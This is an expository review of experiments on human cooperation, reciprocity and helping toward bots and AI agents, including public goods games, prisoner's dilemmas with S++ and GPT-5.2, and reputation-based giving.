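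In a group of *n* members, *h* of them human, each token contributed returns *hr*/*n* to the humans in total, where *r* is the multiplier. The humans gain as a group from contributing only if this is more than 1. In a group of four, two humans need a multiplier above 2. A single human needs one above 4, but the game is then no longer a dilemma, because she gains personally by contributing.

This complicates the meaning of "exploitation". By the definition used so far, a player exploits the others if she keeps her tokens while expecting everyone else to contribute. In a group of three humans and one bot, like those that Mutzner and colleagues studied, she gains 62.5 tokens by doing this and the other two humans lose 75 between them. With two humans and two bots, she still gains 62.5 but the other human loses only 37.5, so the humans together are 25 tokens better off. Someone who cared equally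 about every person's earnings would therefore keep her tokens in the second group, just as a selfish player would. She would be taking advantage of the other human, but we couldn't tell from her choice whether she was willing to take advantage of the bots.

If contributions fall as an experimenter replaces humans with bots, people may simply be refusing to waste money. The experimenter can test this by paying each bot's share to a person outside the group. Each token then returns 1.5 tokens to people regardless of the number of bots, so any remaining drop needs another explanation. Raising the multiplier to 3 would also work in a group of two humans and two bots. Each token would return 1.5 tokens to the two humans, and contributing it would still cost the giver a quarter of a token.

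In a two-player prisoner's dilemma with a bot whose earnings go to no one, only the human player can gain or lose. If she defects on a cooperative bot, her behaviour counts as exploitation, but it doesn't show that she would harm another person for money.

People may work hard partly because their colleagues share in a team bonus. In *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo attribute the poor performance of people who worked with robots under team pay partly to a lack of altruism toward the robots. They also point to a lack of social pressure, since a robot does not make a slow worker feel watched. Giving the robot's share to a person might restore the altruism but would probably not restore the social pressure.

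### How much apparent kindness is confusion

When a group consists of one human and several computers, there is no other person in the group to benefit from the human's contributions, so researchers can measure how much giving comes from misunderstanding the payoffs.

*Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (Houser and Kurzban, 2002) compared 20 students who played in groups of four humans with 32 who each played with three computers. In each of ten rounds, every player had 50 tokens to keep or contribute to the group. A token was worth one cent to a player who kept it, or half a cent to each group member if contributed. Players in the computer groups knew that their partners were computers. Before each round, they were told exactly how much the computers would contribute, which did not depend on their own choice.

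People in the computer groups still contributed 28.6% of their tokens, compared with 52.8% in the human groups. Houser and Kurzban attributed everything people gave in the computer groups to confusion and concluded that confusion accounts for about half of contributions among humans. One participant explained afterwards, "I received a larger payoff by investing in the group exchange," which was impossible with these payoffs.

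The estimate could be too high or too low. Confusion may explain less than the researchers inferred, because some players may have wanted to save the experimenter money or avoid looking greedy, and others may not have believed the instructions. But announcing the computers' contributions may have made the payoffs easier to understand than they were in the human groups, which would make the estimate too low.

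Houser and Kurzban also argued that falling confusion explains the whole decline in contributions over the ten rounds. Contributions fell from 46% to 14% with computers but only from 62% to 51% with humans. If confusion was equal in both kinds of group, contributions for social reasons must have risen from 16% of tokens to 37%. That is possible, but it seems more likely that people learned faster when they played with computers. In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, a comment on the earlier paper, Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008) kept participants confused by withholding the information they needed to understand the game. Learning under those conditions explained only 41% of the change in contributions in the standard game.

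A stronger version of the confusion argument concerns conditional cooperation, in which people contribute more when others do. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) tested whether people match computers' contributions as they match those of humans. Each participant had 20 units and played with three computers that contributed at random, and the experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6. According to results ZME Science quotes from the paper, 36 of the 72 participants contributed more when the computers contributed more, and 15 contributed nothing regardless of what the computers contributed. These proportions are close to those in human groups. The same participants then clicked a button to confirm they understood that they would now play with people, and behaved much as before.

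People who misunderstood how to maximise their income also contributed more. Burton-Chellew argues in *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* (2016), a University of Oxford statement, that many so-called conditional cooperators believe generosity will make them money. A player who believes this may match others' contributions for selfish reasons.

The much larger replication in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* tested whether people give to computers because the form prompts them to. For 64 participants, every box on the form already contained a zero, so a player who wanted to give nothing could leave it unchanged. Even so, 70% changed the entries to give the computers something.

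### Replies to the confusion argument

Better teaching should remove contributions that come from confusion. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave participants more training than earlier studies had. Participants contributed significantly more with humans than with computers, and the mix of behavioural types also differed. The researchers suggest that those who still gave to computers were mostly following social norms.

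Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that the experiments cannot show that the extra training reduced confusion, because they had no comparison group with the usual, shorter training. They also see the substantial contributions to computers as a sign that confusion remained. Strømland and colleagues cite a study of 2,042 people in which about 40% misidentified the most profitable choice after passing a quiz. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Reply to Strømland et al*, answer that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

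*Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* provides the comparison that Wang and colleagues lacked. The researchers told some participants, but not others, which strategies maximise their own income and the group's income. The information had no significant effect on contributions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people contribute because they do not know the profitable choice, unless many participants failed to absorb what they read.

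Giving to a computer might also be a social habit. In *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, people playing a prisoner's dilemma cooperated about as often with a computer as with a human, but defected 16% more with a roulette wheel. Someone who misread the payoffs should have treated all three alike. However, participants did not know how the computer worked, and some may have expected it to respond to their earlier choices, which would give even a selfish player a reason to cooperate.

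Even if people give to computers out of habit, the usual interpretation of games among humans is still in doubt. As *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* points out, the same habit could also lead them to give to strangers in a laboratory. Neither contribution would then show a considered concern for the recipient.

Researchers also disagree about why contributions decline. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) showed 616 people either their own payoffs or their groupmates' decisions, whereas most experiments show both. They concluded that people mainly learn from their payoffs how to earn more. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012) found that simple learning could not produce the pattern usually attributed to conditional cooperators. Together, the experiments make it likely that confusion accounts for a large part of contributions in public goods games, but they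 do not support a fixed figure such as one half.

Simpler games leave less room for confusion. In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, only 3% to 5% of people chose the generous option when it did not raise the total and no person received the machine's earnings. The researchers attribute these choices to confusion or to a wish to look good to the experimenter. Confusion this rare cannot explain why people gave so much more when a person did receive the machine's earnings.

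### Cooperating with a crowd of known bots

In *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani (2025) deliberately made the payoffs hard to work out. They had 1,997 people in Britain play 11 rounds against 20 scripted bots. Half of the participants knew their opponents were bots, while the instructions for the other half called the opponents "players".

A participant who cooperated earned 6 points for each bot that cooperated and 4 for each bot that defected. If she defected, she earned 10 points for each bot that cooperated and nothing for each bot that defected. The choice that fewer bots made therefore always earned her more. When two of the 20 bots cooperated, she earned 84 points by cooperating and 20 by defecting; when 18 did, she earned 116 by cooperating and 180 by defecting. The share of cooperating bots rose from 10% in the first round to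 90% in the last, so she would have earned the most by switching to defecting halfway through.

Many participants did not switch. When the bots were evenly split, 63.9% of participants cooperated, and 51.7% still did when 90% of the bots cooperated. The two options were neutrally labelled A and B, so people had little reason to see either as kind. Knowing that their opponents were bots changed people's beliefs about how those opponents chose, but changed cooperation by only about one percentage point. People gave up as much money against known bots as against unspecified players, so concern for other people is unlikely to explain why they did it.

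The researchers classified 30% of participants as herding because they cooperated more often when most bots cooperated than when most bots defected. They compared this figure with a theoretical expectation of zero, which is too strict a standard because each participant played only five rounds on either side of the even split. If everyone had tossed a coin in every round, about 38% would have met the definition of herding. The 30% may therefore include many people who were guessing rather than following the crowd. The comparison between the two labels does not depend on this classification, and with about 1,000 people in each group, it would very probably have detected a difference of ten percentage points.

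## Returning a bot's cooperation over repeated rounds

When two players meet over repeated rounds and see each other's moves, each can treat the other as the other treated them. This is called direct reciprocity. Returning cooperation is positive reciprocity, and returning defection is negative reciprocity. In indirect reciprocity, by contrast, people help those who have a reputation for helping others.

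People can treat a bot worse than a human over repeated rounds by cooperating less from the start, whatever the bot does, or by responding less to what it does. In *Separating conditional and unconditional cooperation in a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2017) make the same distinction between reciprocity and "cooperation bias", a general readiness to cooperate with a partner. In their experiments, participants showed a stronger cooperation bias toward smiling partners than toward angry-looking ones.

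With invented numbers, the two possibilities look like this:

| Partner | Cooperates after partner cooperated | Cooperates after partner defected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Bot, lower starting level | 65% | 15% | 50 points |
| Bot, weaker response | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

In the second row, a bot gains as much from behaving well as a human does, although people cooperate less with the bot throughout. In the third row, people reward the bot less for cooperating and punish it less for defecting.

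### Tit-for-tat, move by move

Tit-for-tat opens with cooperation and then copies its partner's last move. Suppose a participant plays five rounds against it in the game where two senders earn 80 cents each and a player who keeps her money while the other sends earns 120. She tries keeping once, in the third round:

| Round | Participant | Tit-for-tat | Participant earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends | Sends | 80 |
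| 2 | Sends | Sends | 80 |
| 3 | Keeps | Sends | 120 |
| 4 | Sends | Keeps | 0 |
| 5 | Sends | Sends | 80 |

She earns 360 cents, but would have earned 400 if she had sent her money every time. Keeping it in round 3 gains her 40 cents but costs her 80 in round 4, when she sends again and the bot does not. If she kept her money in all five rounds, she would earn 120 cents once and 40 four times, or 280 in total. She can keep her money without losing any later only in a round that she knows is the last.

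Even a selfish player should cooperate with tit-for-tat, so a bot that cooperates in every round is a better test of goodwill. Against that bot, a player who always keeps earns 600 cents and one who always sends earns 400. Anyone who sends therefore gives up money, since the bot would cooperate even if she kept.

### A learning bot with a hidden identity

Tit-for-tat does well in the prisoner's dilemma but poorly in many other games. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) looked for an algorithm that could cooperate in many kinds of game, with unfamiliar partners, after only a few rounds of learning. They ran 25 algorithms against one another in games with two players and two choices. S++ ranked first or second on all six measures, whether the games lasted 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds.

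S++ contains a set of simpler strategies and switches between them. Some of these strategies aim at a particular split of the payoffs and punish a partner who departs from it, some aim at a split without punishing, and one learns from experience. S++ first calculates the highest payoff that each strategy could bring. It then discards those that fall short of its aspiration level, which is the average payoff per round that it treats as achievable. It picks one of the remaining strategies, follows it for *m* rounds and updates the aspiration level:

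new aspiration = λ*ᵐ* × old aspiration + (1 − λ*ᵐ*) × average payoff over the last *m* rounds

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the algorithm adjusts. Suppose mutual cooperation gives 3 points a round, the aspiration level is 3, and λ*ᵐ* is 0.8. If a partner's defections hold S++ to an average of 1 point, its aspiration level falls to 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. S++ can then select strategies that involve less than full cooperation.

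S++ soon cooperated with copies of itself, but not reliably with people. Across four games, it and its human partners both cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds, and pairs of humans did not cooperate consistently either. Crandall and colleagues then built S#, a version that could send and respond to messages from a fixed list. In their final study, with 66 people and three games, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both in pairs of humans and when a human played with S#.

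Once S# and its partner were cooperating, S# typically continued. Many people stopped cooperating, and nearly always earned less as a result. Some also broke promises made in their messages, whereas S# usually carried out the plans it proposed.

The interface hid the partner's identity, and participants thought S# was human about as often as they thought actual humans were. The study therefore shows that a bot's behaviour and messages can draw as much cooperation as a person's, at least when people do not know they are playing against a bot.

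### Disclosing that the partner is a bot

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, tested how people play when they know their partner is a bot. They recruited 698 people online for at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, without messages. Of these, 348 played against the bot S++. The researchers told 188 of them the truth and told the other 160 that their partner was human. The remaining 350 people played against a person. The researchers told 170 of them the truth and told the other 180 that their partner was a bot.

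Participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with the bot S++ and 41% with humans. The difference grew during the game because cooperation between humans declined while cooperation with S++ held steady. Participants' beliefs about their partner had a larger effect than whether the partner was actually a bot. They cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed they were playing against a bot, which cancelled the advantage S++ had when it passed as human. For much of the game, people cooperated less with a disclosed bot than with a known human, and the gap closed only because cooperation between humans declined.

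In the first round, labelling a partner as a bot or a human made no detectable difference to how much people cooperated. In the second and third rounds, people cooperated less with a supposed bot than with a supposed human that had cooperated the same number of times. The label may have changed how people responded to a partner's moves, rather than how willing they were to cooperate at first. But the first-round estimate is imprecise, and the true gap in that round could be almost as large as the later ones.

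The label gap did not close over the 50 rounds. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 people, before they played a disclosed bot, that according to the data they would do better if they treated it like a human. These people behaved much like those who had not received the advice. The advice was probably sound, since people who cooperated more with bots tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58).

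The lack of recovery in cooperation is weaker evidence than it seems, because S++ adapts to its partner. Its aspiration level started at the payoff for mutual cooperation and fell as people defected. It fell further when people knew they were playing against a bot, and a lower aspiration level makes S++ less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. The disclosed bot may therefore have become a worse partner than the hidden one, and some of the lasting gap may have been a response to its behaviour. People who distrusted the bot at the start also didn't see a partner that always cooperated.

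### Four fixed strategies under two labels

A bot with a fixed script removes most of this problem. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) ran two preregistered online experiments in which 4,171 people in the United States made 83,411 decisions. Each participant first played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a program that the researchers described as either a robot or another participant. The program played tit-for-tat, always cooperated, always defected or chose at random. Participants did not know how many rounds there would be, so they could not plan to defect in the last one.

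After these ten rounds, each participant played ten more with a new partner, a real person whom the researchers truthfully described as human.

The results are odds ratios. The odds of cooperating are the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting, so a person who cooperates 70% of the time has odds of 70/30, or 2.33. An odds ratio of 0.35 multiplies these odds down to 0.82, which corresponds to cooperating 45% of the time. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. These are estimates for an individual participant, and differences in the average of a whole group are usually smaller. The table compares each strategy with random choice and the bot label with the human label:

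| First partner | Cooperation with that partner (study 1 / study 2) | Cooperation with the next, human partner (study 1 / study 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Played tit-for-tat | 2.53 / 3.99 | 3.11 / 1.93 |
| Always cooperated | 2.34 / 2.62 | 1.86 / 1.60 |
| Always defected | 0.56 / similar at first, then lower | similar at first, then lower in both |
| Had the bot label | 0.35 / 0.52 | 0.48 / 0.74 |

People cooperated more with a first partner that played tit-for-tat or always cooperated than with one that chose at random, and these differences grew over the rounds. Whether the partner was labelled a bot also affected people's choices in both studies. At any point in the game, people who had not yet defected were about one and a half times as likely to defect if they thought their partner was a bot.

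Labelling a partner as a bot changed how people responded to its behaviour, as well as how much they cooperated overall. Over the ten rounds, people became less likely to cooperate with an always-cooperating bot than with a supposed human that did the same. They were also slower to stop cooperating with an always-defecting bot. By round 7 of the first study, they cooperated with it more than with a supposed human that always defected, so the slower decline cannot be only because cooperation with the bot started lower and had less far to fall. Harrell and Traeger suggest that people may have been trying to coax the bot into cooperating, or that they tolerate behaviour from a bot that they would resent in a person.

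In the second study, people responded less strongly to a cooperative bot from the beginning. When the partner was labeled human, playing tit-for-tat instead of choosing at random multiplied the odds that people cooperated by 3.99. Combining the published estimates gives only about 1.9 for a partner labeled a bot. The corresponding figures for a partner that always cooperated are 2.62 and about 1.1, so at first a bot gained almost nothing by always cooperating instead of choosing at random. This resembles the third row of the invented example, in which people both reward and punish a bot less than a human.

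Smaller studies also find that people reciprocate with machines, but they don't always find that people do so less than with humans. *Investigating cooperation with robotic peers* (Zanatto, Patacchiola and colleagues, 2019) reports that people answered a robot's cooperation with cooperation and its selfishness with selfishness, as they do with humans. Verginer and colleagues describe prisoner's dilemma and ultimatum game experiments in which Sandoval and colleagues found less cooperation with bots but no difference in reciprocity. However, a modest weakening of reciprocity is hard to detect, and the experiments by Harrell and Traeger were large enough to find effects that a small experiment would miss.

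Their instructions did not mention where the bot's earnings went. Reciprocity toward machines depended on this in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, so some of the weak response to cooperative bots may come from a belief that returning their cooperation benefits nobody.

### What people carry over to the next human partner

The last column of the table shows that the effects outlasted the first game. People who had played with a bot cooperated less with the next person, and people whose first partner had cooperated, whether human or bot, cooperated more. The two effects were independent. In the second study, the odds of cooperating with the next person were about 1.4 times as high (0.74 × 1.93) after playing with a tit-for-tat bot as after playing with a human who played randomly, and 1.93 times as high after playing with a supposed human who played tit-for-tat.

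The first study probably exaggerated the carry-over. It paired people from the same condition, so someone who had just faced an always-defecting bot met another person who had too, and each could make the other less cooperative. Participants who had first met a bot were also more likely to doubt that their second partner, who was human, was a person. In the second study, Harrell and Traeger paired people regardless of condition, and this difference in suspicion disappeared. The label still had an effect, but a smaller one. For someone who would otherwise cooperate 70% of the time, an odds ratio of 0.74 means a fall to about 63%.

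The benefit of a cooperative first partner also faded faster in the second study. It was gone by the third round with the new partner for people who had met an unconditional cooperator, and by the fifth for those who had met tit-for-tat. The harm from an always-defecting partner became significant only in the fourth round and lasted to the end.

Harrell and Traeger attribute part of the label's carry-over to empathy. In the second study, after participants learned whether their first partner was a bot but before they played, they rated their compassion for it and their effort to see things from its point of view. They reported less of both for a bot. When the researchers accounted for these ratings, the odds ratio for having met a bot moved from 0.74 to 0.82, so empathy could explain some of the effect but not most of it. However, the researchers did not vary empathy, and people who report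 more of it may be more cooperative in general.

It is also unclear whether bots made anyone less cooperative than before the experiment, because every participant first played with either a bot or a supposed human, and nobody went straight to the second game. Ten rounds with a bot may have lowered cooperation with the next person, or ten rounds with a supposed human may have raised it. People who switched from a bot to a human also had to adjust to a new kind of partner, unlike those who stayed with humans.

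### Repeated games with a language model

The programs in these experiments either could not talk or chose their messages from a list. Anwar and Georgalos studied a partner that can hold a conversation. Of their 234 participants, 180 played against GPT-5.2 in a laboratory at Lancaster University and 54 played against one another. Everyone knew which kind of partner they had. Each participant played seven games, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. The researchers reset the model before each game so that it had no memory of the last one.

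In each round, two players who both cooperated earned 30 points each, and two who both defected earned 17 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator earned nothing. A game lasted five rounds on average, so a player who always cooperated with a tit-for-tat partner could expect 150 points (5 × 30). A player who always defected against the same partner could expect 105 points, with 37 in the first round and 17 in each of the other four.

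Some participants could not chat with the model, some chatted once before each game, and some chatted before every round. The human pairs chatted before every round. The strategy shares in the table are estimates from a statistical model that fits a mixture of simple rules to people's choices.

| | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, one chat per game | GPT-5.2, chat every round | Human, chat every round |
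|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, all games | 49% | 84% | 85% | 76% |
| Cooperation, last three games | 55% | 84% | 83% | 80% |
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Other rules | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64% of games, and the human defected first in nearly all of those. The model cooperated in the first round of at least 90% of games and then played much like tit-for-tat, so people who always defected earned less than they could have. Anwar and Georgalos interpret this as the exploitation of cooperative machines that Karpus and colleagues described, and conclude that chat removes the machine penalty. But they did not ask people what they expected the model to do, so some may have defected to protect themselves. They also did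 not test human pairs without chat, so we don't know whether these participants would have treated human partners any better under the same conditions.

A single conversation before each game raised cooperation by 35 points, and further conversations added almost nothing. In the chats, the model usually proposed a rule, such as copying the participant's last move, and then kept to it. It seldom defected first, so later messages were rarely needed to restore cooperation. Pairs of humans wrote much less, typically two words at a time, and only 3% of their messages contained a recognisable rule for the game.

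People who chatted every round cooperated slightly more with GPT-5.2 than with another human, though the data are compatible with anything from no difference to about 17 points in the model's favour. The bot label may still have reduced cooperation, since the model also behaved differently from a human partner and its good behaviour may have made up for the penalty. In the experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, the label reduced cooperation by about ten points, even though the bot was better than people at keeping cooperation going. Only a group that believed GPT-5.2 was human could have revealed a similar penalty here.

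The comparison also depends on which human pairs are used. In a March 2026 version of the paper, Anwar and Georgalos had no human pairs of their own and compared 126 people who chatted with GPT-5.2 to 108 people who had played each other in an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler. Cooperation in those human pairs rose to 94% in the last three games with one chat per game and 99% with a chat every round. With the model, it stayed at about 82%, and the researchers concluded that people did not come to trust an AI as they trust each other. Their own human pairs later reached only 80%, and the October version no longer included that conclusion. The high rates in the earlier experiment's human pairs remain unexplained, since it had added random errors to the players' moves, which should have made cooperation harder.

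The strategy estimates, which suggest that people reciprocate with humans but cooperate unconditionally with an AI, need similar caution. People who always cooperate make the same moves as people who play tit-for-tat or grim trigger until a defection occurs. When people chatted with the model, fewer than one round in six came after a defection, so many of those classed as unconditional cooperators may have been ready to punish a defection but never faced one. The results also come from one model with one set of instructions. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that people's cooperation can depend on whether researchers have made a model fair, selfish or unconditionally cooperative.

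Reciprocity is thus enough to keep people cooperating with a known bot, especially if they can first agree on a rule with it. Labelling a partner as a bot reduces cooperation most when the partner never retaliates. In both studies by Harrell and Traeger, the gap in cooperation between partners labelled human and bot widened over the rounds when the partner always cooperated, but they report no widening for tit-for-tat. A participant who defects on a tit-for-tat bot loses money in the next round, whatever she thinks of bots. If the bot always cooperates, only her own restraint stops her from defecting for the extra money, and people show less restraint toward a bot.

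## Helping a bot at a cost to oneself

A player who cooperates with a tit-for-tat bot can expect it to cooperate in return, but a worker who stops packing to free a jammed robot may get nothing back from it. A selfish worker will then help only if somebody else rewards her.

People are less willing to help bots than humans when money is involved, and Zhou and colleagues' pooled estimate of this gap was medium to large. People do help bots in other ways, such as when passers-by push delivery robots out of the snow.

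### Indirect reciprocity, step by step

One reason to help is reputation. Suppose A helps B, who does nothing in return. C sees this and later helps A because A helped B. This is called indirect reciprocity. Pires and Santos explain in *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* that the long-term benefits of a good reputation can outweigh what the helper gives up.

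Indirect reciprocity also happens outside the laboratory. In *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016) created profiles on a website where members do free favours for one another. The profiles differed only in their record of past favours. When the researchers used them to request favours, members were more likely to help the profiles that had helped others.

This process could fail at two points if B is a bot. A may be unwilling to help B, even with C watching. Or A may help, and C may not think the help deserves a reward.

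Whether A benefits from helping B depends on how strongly C responds. Suppose A and C have one token each, and a token doubles in value when its owner gives it away. A gives up one token to help B and receives the value of two if C helps her. A therefore gains on average only if helping B raises the chance that C will help her by more than 50 percentage points.

### A ring of four with known or hidden bots

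Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, tested both points in two preregistered experiments. In the first, two participants and two bots formed a ring. In each round, every member had ten tokens and could send any number of them to the next member, who received double that number. Nobody could send tokens back to the member who gave to her. Before deciding, a participant learned how many tokens her recipient had just given to someone else, but not how many she had received herself.

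Every ring contained two bots. The researchers told about half of the 2,192 participants which members were bots and the others that everyone was human. The bots rewarded generosity and punished selfishness by sending a recipient as many tokens as that recipient had just given.

Participants who knew about the bots gave 0.54 fewer tokens per round than those who did not, and the reduction came from people whose recipient was a bot. These people gave about 0.7 fewer tokens than people who gave to a bot they thought was human, a figure that combines the published estimates. People in the same rings who gave to another human gave about as much as those who did not know about the bots.

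The effect is small, less than one of the ten tokens, but it could spread around the ring. For each token that a recipient had held back from someone else, participants gave her 0.38 tokens less and a bot gave her one token less. Someone who held back tokens from a bot therefore tended to receive less herself.

In two of the rounds, Harrell and Traeger asked participants how much they cared about their reputation and whether their recipient deserved help. Knowing about the bots had no detectable effect on how much people cared about their reputation, but they thought a known bot deserved help less than a human who had given the same amount. When the researchers accounted for this judgement, the remaining gap in giving was about 0.4 tokens and no longer statistically significant, which suggests that the judgement explains part of the gap. However, using only two rounds makes any gap harder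 to detect, and people who had already decided to give little may have rated the bot as undeserving to justify their choice.

### Helping a bot in front of an observer

In the second experiment, 1,985 new participants each decided 16 times whether to give away a token, which again doubled in value for the recipient. They had a different partner each time, and the researchers always told them truthfully whether the partner was a person or a bot. Some decisions were private. In others, a third party would see the choice and could then give the participant a token.

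The table shows the chance that a typical participant gave her token, calculated from the published statistical model. Percentages for the whole sample would be somewhat closer to 50%.

| | Recipient is a person | Recipient is a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Private choice | 57% | 15% |
| Observer can respond | 81% | 47% |

People were roughly three times as likely to give to a bot when they were observed. Even then, they helped a bot slightly less readily than they helped a person when unobserved. Whether the observer was a person or a bot made no detectable difference, so participants seem to have cared about their reputation with either.

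The gap between how participants treated people and bots is much larger here than in the ring. This may be because each participant in this experiment made decisions about both people and bots, which made the contrast easy to notice. In the ring, each participant had the same recipient throughout.

### How people judge those who help or refuse bots

In the remaining decisions, participants took the role of C. They learned whether A had given a token to B and then decided whether to give their own token to A. The table shows how many gave A their token.

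| A and B | A had given to B | A had refused |
|---|---|---|
| A person and a person | 68% | 16% |
| A person and a bot | 63% | 22% |
| A bot and a person | 43% | 12% |
| A bot and a bot | 43% | 11% |

People rewarded someone slightly less for helping a bot than for helping a person, and were more forgiving of someone who had refused to help a bot. Both differences were statistically significant. When the helper was itself a bot, it did not matter whom it had helped.

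Because of these differences, a selfish player who predicted the responses correctly would roughly break even by helping a person but lose by helping a bot. Helping a person raised the chance of a reward from a human observer by 52 percentage points, just over the 50 needed to recover the token spent. Helping a bot raised it by 41 points, which returns 0.82 of a token on average.

A bot can still earn some goodwill. Participants gave to generous bots about twice as often as to people who had refused to help. But they gave to generous people even more often, so a good record helped a bot less than it helped a person.

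Harrell and Traeger did not tell participants what would happen to tokens given to bots, so participants may have believed the tokens would be wasted. They argue that this cannot fully explain their results, because von Schenk and colleagues found a gap between how people treated humans and machines even when another participant received the machine's earnings. But that gap was much smaller than when no person received them, so a belief that the tokens would be wasted could explain much of the reluctance to help bots in Harrell and Traeger's study, and perhaps the view that bots deserve less.

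### Sharing, punishment and trust

Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, added punishment. Their five online studies had 7,917 participants and used four roles:

- The Beneficiary starts with nothing.
- The Helper has money and either splits it equally with the Beneficiary or keeps it all.
- The Punisher sees the Helper's choice. If the Helper kept everything, the Punisher can give up a quarter of her own money to take away half of the Helper's.
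- The Trustor learns what the Helper or the Punisher did, and decides how much money to send that player. The amount triples, and the player decides how much to return.

Trustors were always human, but bots could fill the other roles. The main comparison, in the second study, was between human and bot Beneficiaries when everyone else was human:

| | Human Beneficiary | Bot Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
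| Helpers who shared | 86% | 59% |
| Share of their money that Trustors sent to a Helper who shared | 68% | 63% |
| Share of their money that Trustors sent to a Helper who kept everything | 14% | 27% |
| Punishers who punished a Helper for keeping everything | 48% | 27% |

Sharing with a person raised the amount that Trustors sent by 54 percentage points. Sharing with a bot raised it by 36 points, two thirds as much. Most of the gap arose because Trustors were more lenient toward Helpers who had kept everything from a bot than toward those who had kept everything from a person. The five-point difference between Helpers who had shared with a person and those who had shared with a bot was not statistically significant, although Harrell and Traeger later found a significant difference of the same size with a larger sample and a different measure.

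Punishers also gained less by defending a bot. Punishing a Helper who had refused to share with a person increased trust in the Punisher by 21 points, but punishing one who had refused to share with a bot increased it by only 5. Makovi and colleagues describe a possible cascade in which Punishers punish less because they gain little by defending bots, and Helpers then have less to fear from refusing to share.

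People expected bots to share, even though they were less willing to punish someone for refusing to share with a bot. When a bot Helper refused to share with a person, 42% of Punishers punished it, which is not significantly different from the 48% who punished a human Helper.

Fifty-nine percent of Helpers shared with a bot, and Makovi and colleagues argue that people help bots to show other humans that they are trustworthy. In the later one-shot experiment, people rarely gave to bots in private, which is consistent with this explanation. However, observers there had the same effect whether they were humans or bots, so people may want to impress bots too. When explaining their decisions, 47% of Helpers with a human Beneficiary mentioned morality or another general principle, compared with 21% of those with a bot. Only one of the 3,833 participants whose written reasons the researchers analysed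 mentioned the welfare of the experimenters, so few people seem to have considered the research budget when deciding whether to keep or share money.

### Does agreement about the norm matter?

People who aren't sure whether others expect them to help bots can't be sure what to infer about someone who refuses. In their third study, Makovi and colleagues asked Trustors to estimate how many participants believed that the Helper should share. Trustors whose estimates were ten points higher rewarded sharing by about 2.6 points more, after adjustment for their own views and other factors. Trustors generally underestimated the level of agreement.

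The last two studies tested whether telling people about this agreement changes their behaviour. In the fourth, Trustors from the second study returned about a year later, and the researchers told them that 93% of people in a similar study thought the Helper should share. The trust that a bot gained by sharing with a person rose from 44 points to 55, but the trust that a person gained by sharing with a bot did not clearly change. In the fifth, which compared separate groups, the trust that a person gained by sharing with a bot rose from 37 points to 46, and there was no clear change for bots that shared.

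The pooled results of the two studies support an effect of the message on the trust that people gain by sharing with bots, but its effect on bots themselves remains uncertain. The evidence is weaker than a normal randomised comparison because the analysis kept only participants who believed the message, and about 20% in the fifth study did not. People who readily believe that most others favour sharing with bots may already be more inclined to reward it, while the group that received no message still included people who would have doubted it.

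A mathematical model by Pires and Santos (2025) gives more hopeful results. In a simulated population that adapts over time, limited contact with an agent that follows a fixed strategy helps the population recognise when a refusal to help is justified, and cooperation increases. This mechanism depends on how people judge one another, but the experiments suggest that people judge one another less strictly when the one in need is a bot.

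### An excluded agent and a trapped robot

People seem more willing to help a bot that has visibly been treated unfairly. In *Humans mindlessly treat AI virtual agents as social beings*, Zhou, Porat and Van Zalk (2024) had 244 participants each play Cyberball, an online ball-tossing game, with an AI agent and another human. In some games the other human threw the ball to both the participant and the agent, and in others only to the participant.

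When the agent was excluded, participants threw to it more and felt more sympathy for it, as people do for excluded humans. Brogan's *Humans protect AI bots from playtime exclusion, finds Imperial study* reports that participants were 18 to 62 years old, and that older ones were more likely both to perceive the unfairness and to make up for it.

However, participants did not think less of the human who had excluded the agent, whereas people usually dislike someone who excludes another person. People are similarly lenient toward those who refuse to give money to bots. The extra throws are therefore not evidence that participants were as concerned for the agent as they would be for a person. Zhou, Porat and Van Zalk compared their results with earlier research on excluded humans rather than with a human group of their own, so they could have missed a moderate difference in how much people compensated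 for the exclusion.

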